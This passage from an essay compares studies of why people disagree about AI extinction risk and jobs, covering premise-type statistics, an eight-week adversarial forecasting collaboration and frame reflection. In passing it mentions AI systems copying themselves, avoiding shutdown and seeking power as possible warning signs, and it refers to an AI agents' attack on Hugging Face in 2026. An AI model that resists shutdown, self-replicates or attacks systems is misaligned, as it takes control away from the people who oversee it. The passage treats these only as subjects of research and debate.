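- **Definitions:** what a word covers.
- **Values:** what is good or bad.

They also filled in the unstated premises that a guest's argument needed. About three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one of these.

The team then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. For these pairs, the models identified the incompatible premises and the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else.

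One pair is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence. They agree that human extinction would be unacceptable. Their disagreement stems partly from a forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and partly from a causal question about whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one. It also has a factual source. LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, and Yampolskiy replies that this history doesn't apply to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

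A type of premise could cause many disagreements simply because speakers use it often. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all the premises:

| Type | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: roots | Jobs: premises | Jobs: roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
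| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Definitions account for the small remaining share of the roots of disagreement. On existential risk, about two thirds of the roots are causal claims and forecasts. Speakers state many facts but rarely dispute each other's, and they disagree about values less often than you would expect from how often they appeal to them. On jobs, nearly half of the roots are forecasts, mostly because people disagree about whether AI will create new work as earlier technologies did.

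In arguments about AI companions, by contrast, values account for about a third of the points on which speakers diverge, partly because speakers disagree about whether a friendship with a machine can count as a real one, which more data on lonely people's moods wouldn't settle. Values and definitions each cause more of the disagreement here than their share of the premises predicts, but the sample is small and neither difference is statistically significant.

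Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. But this check covered only the first stage, in which the models broke arguments into premises. It didn't test whether the models correctly identified the roots of a disagreement or sorted those roots into the right types, and the percentages depend on both. The types can also be hard to tell apart. In the example, whether the history of countermeasures "applies" to extinction counts as a factual question, but someone could easily call it a causal one.

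### Eight weeks of trying to agree

AI experts and superforecasters ended the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament far apart on the risk of extinction. Some readers suspected that the two groups had never properly understood each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to establish why they disagree.

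The study took place in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The participants argued on an online forum and in video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

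Every participant in the study estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a permanent tyranny over a large population wouldn't count.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

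The arguments explain little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Participants could describe the other side's reasoning well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

Other scholars who have tried this kind of collaboration report mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey in which scholars reported a change of belief in about 34% of the answers, reported none in 24% and said it was complicated in 41%. Scientists who run an experiment together at least get a result to look at, but nobody could run the experiment that this dispute would require.

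The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics would become more worried if such abilities were found, and the concerned participants would be reassured if they were not. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical sceptic and concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

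An example in the study helps explain why even a good crux has such a small effect. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some warning sign will appear. Her estimate rises to about 3.4% if the sign appears and falls to about 0.4% if it doesn't. Although she takes the evidence seriously, her estimate stays far below 20% in both cases.

The two groups would also learn most from different developments, the concerned participants from progress in alignment research and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or AI systems visibly seeking power. A discovery that mattered a great deal to one group could therefore leave the other's views unchanged. Each group would also learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds, which may be sensible but doesn't help two communities that don't trust each other's experts.

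The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically useful thinking by 2100, compared with 88% in the concerned group. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, compared with 40% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

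Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to deeper assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the observation that humans, a more intelligent species, wiped out many large animals when they arrived. Both observations are true, and there is no obvious way to decide which is the better guide to AI.

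The sample was small, at 22 people, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly. Their views may also have changed since 2023. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, and the agents' attack on Hugging Face in 2026 was a real demonstration, although what it demonstrated is open to interpretation.

### Worried and unworried people are not the two schools

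Koçak and colleagues point out that their results agree with the forecasters' study. Both suggest that people disagree about AI risk mainly because they have different expectations and causal theories, not different morals. That may be true of disagreements about how dangerous AI will be, which was the subject of both studies, but neither study compared longtermists with fairness-focused researchers.

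People can doubt the danger of extinction for opposite reasons. LeCun doubts it and is optimistic about AI, while Timnit Gebru also doubts it but harshly criticises the companies building AI. A study that divides people by how much they fear extinction would group them together, though they disagree about most other things that matter to the fairness-focused school. The sceptics in the forecasting study were nearly all superforecasters, who are skilled at prediction, and the selection process did not require them to have any interest in discrimination or corporate power.

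Koçak and colleagues' method would also miss much of the conflict between the schools, because it detects only incompatible claims about the same proposition. A longtermist might say that losing all future generations would be the worst thing that could happen, while a fairness researcher might say that a welfare office must compensate the people it wrongly accused. The method would find no disagreement because these statements don't contradict each other, but the two people may still compete for the same budget.

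Two people may discuss extinction without revealing their important values. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable, and Gebru would agree too. They can all hold this view without saying whether people who are never born have lost anything, or whether a debt to someone you have harmed comes before a larger benefit to strangers.

Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that speakers leave their values unstated. They reply that their models recover unstated premises, and that 42.5% of the value premises they found were unstated. They add that the forecasters had ample opportunity to express their values over eight weeks. The first reply is reasonable, although a model can recover only the values an argument needs, not the ones that led someone to choose the subject. The second is weaker, because the organisers asked for probabilities and cruxes, not priorities.

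A better test would ask researchers who publish at FAccT and researchers in alignment to divide $100 million between present harms and extinction risk. It would then ask them to divide the money again, with everyone assuming the same probability of extinction, say 2%, and the same effect of each dollar. Most of their disagreement would be about facts if the two groups' budgets moved close together, and about values if the budgets stayed far apart. None of the four studies did anything like this, so we can't use them to estimate how large the moral part of the dispute is.

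### What would count as resolving it?

Koçak and colleagues match each kind of disagreement with a remedy. Evidence can settle disagreements about forecasts, research can narrow disputes about causes, translation can help when definitions differ, and conflicts over values need reframing or negotiation. This scheme is a useful start, but it doesn't fit the forecasters' experience well. They disagreed about a forecast and understood each other, yet their views had hardly changed after eight weeks.

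Donald Schön and Martin Rein, who taught planning and social policy at MIT, offered an explanation for such deadlocks in *Frame Reflection* (1994). They distinguished disagreements that people can settle by looking at the facts from controversies that facts can't settle. In a controversy, the parties have different frames, underlying structures of belief and perception that determine what they notice and count as relevant. Schön had earlier used the example of run-down city districts. Planners who saw "blight" noticed decaying buildings and wanted to clear them, while others saw a natural community, noticed the ties between neighbours and wanted to protect them. Each description implied a different remedy, and a survey of the buildings couldn't show which was right.

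The two schools describe AI in much the same way, but someone who sees a powerful agent with the wrong goal looks for a way to control it, while someone who sees a company's product looks for the person responsible. After the Hugging Face attack, both could accept the investigators' whole report and still see AI as they had before. A frame combines beliefs with values, which is why the forecasters could be so stubborn without any obvious moral conflict. The sceptics used the factual claim that "the world usually changes slowly" to decide which other claims deserved attention.

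Schön and Rein thought a controversy could be resolved without either side winning. They hoped that people would become aware of their own frames, learn to see the situation as their opponents did, and then redesign a particular policy so that both sides could accept it. They thought this was more likely to happen in practical work on a specific case than in a debate about principles. If they were right, the better proposals for critical bridging are suitably small and specific. For example, a safety researcher and a fairness researcher can test one chatbot's safeguards together without agreeing about the long-term future.

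Amsterdam's welfare experiment shows the promise and the main weakness of this approach. The city wanted to make its fraud-detection tool fair, while the Participation Council objected that the system treated poor people as suspects. Hans de Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who were missing out on benefits. This is the kind of redesign Schön and Rein had in mind, because the city could use its data in a way the council might not object to. But a redesign needs the consent of whoever is in charge, and the city had already overruled the council once.
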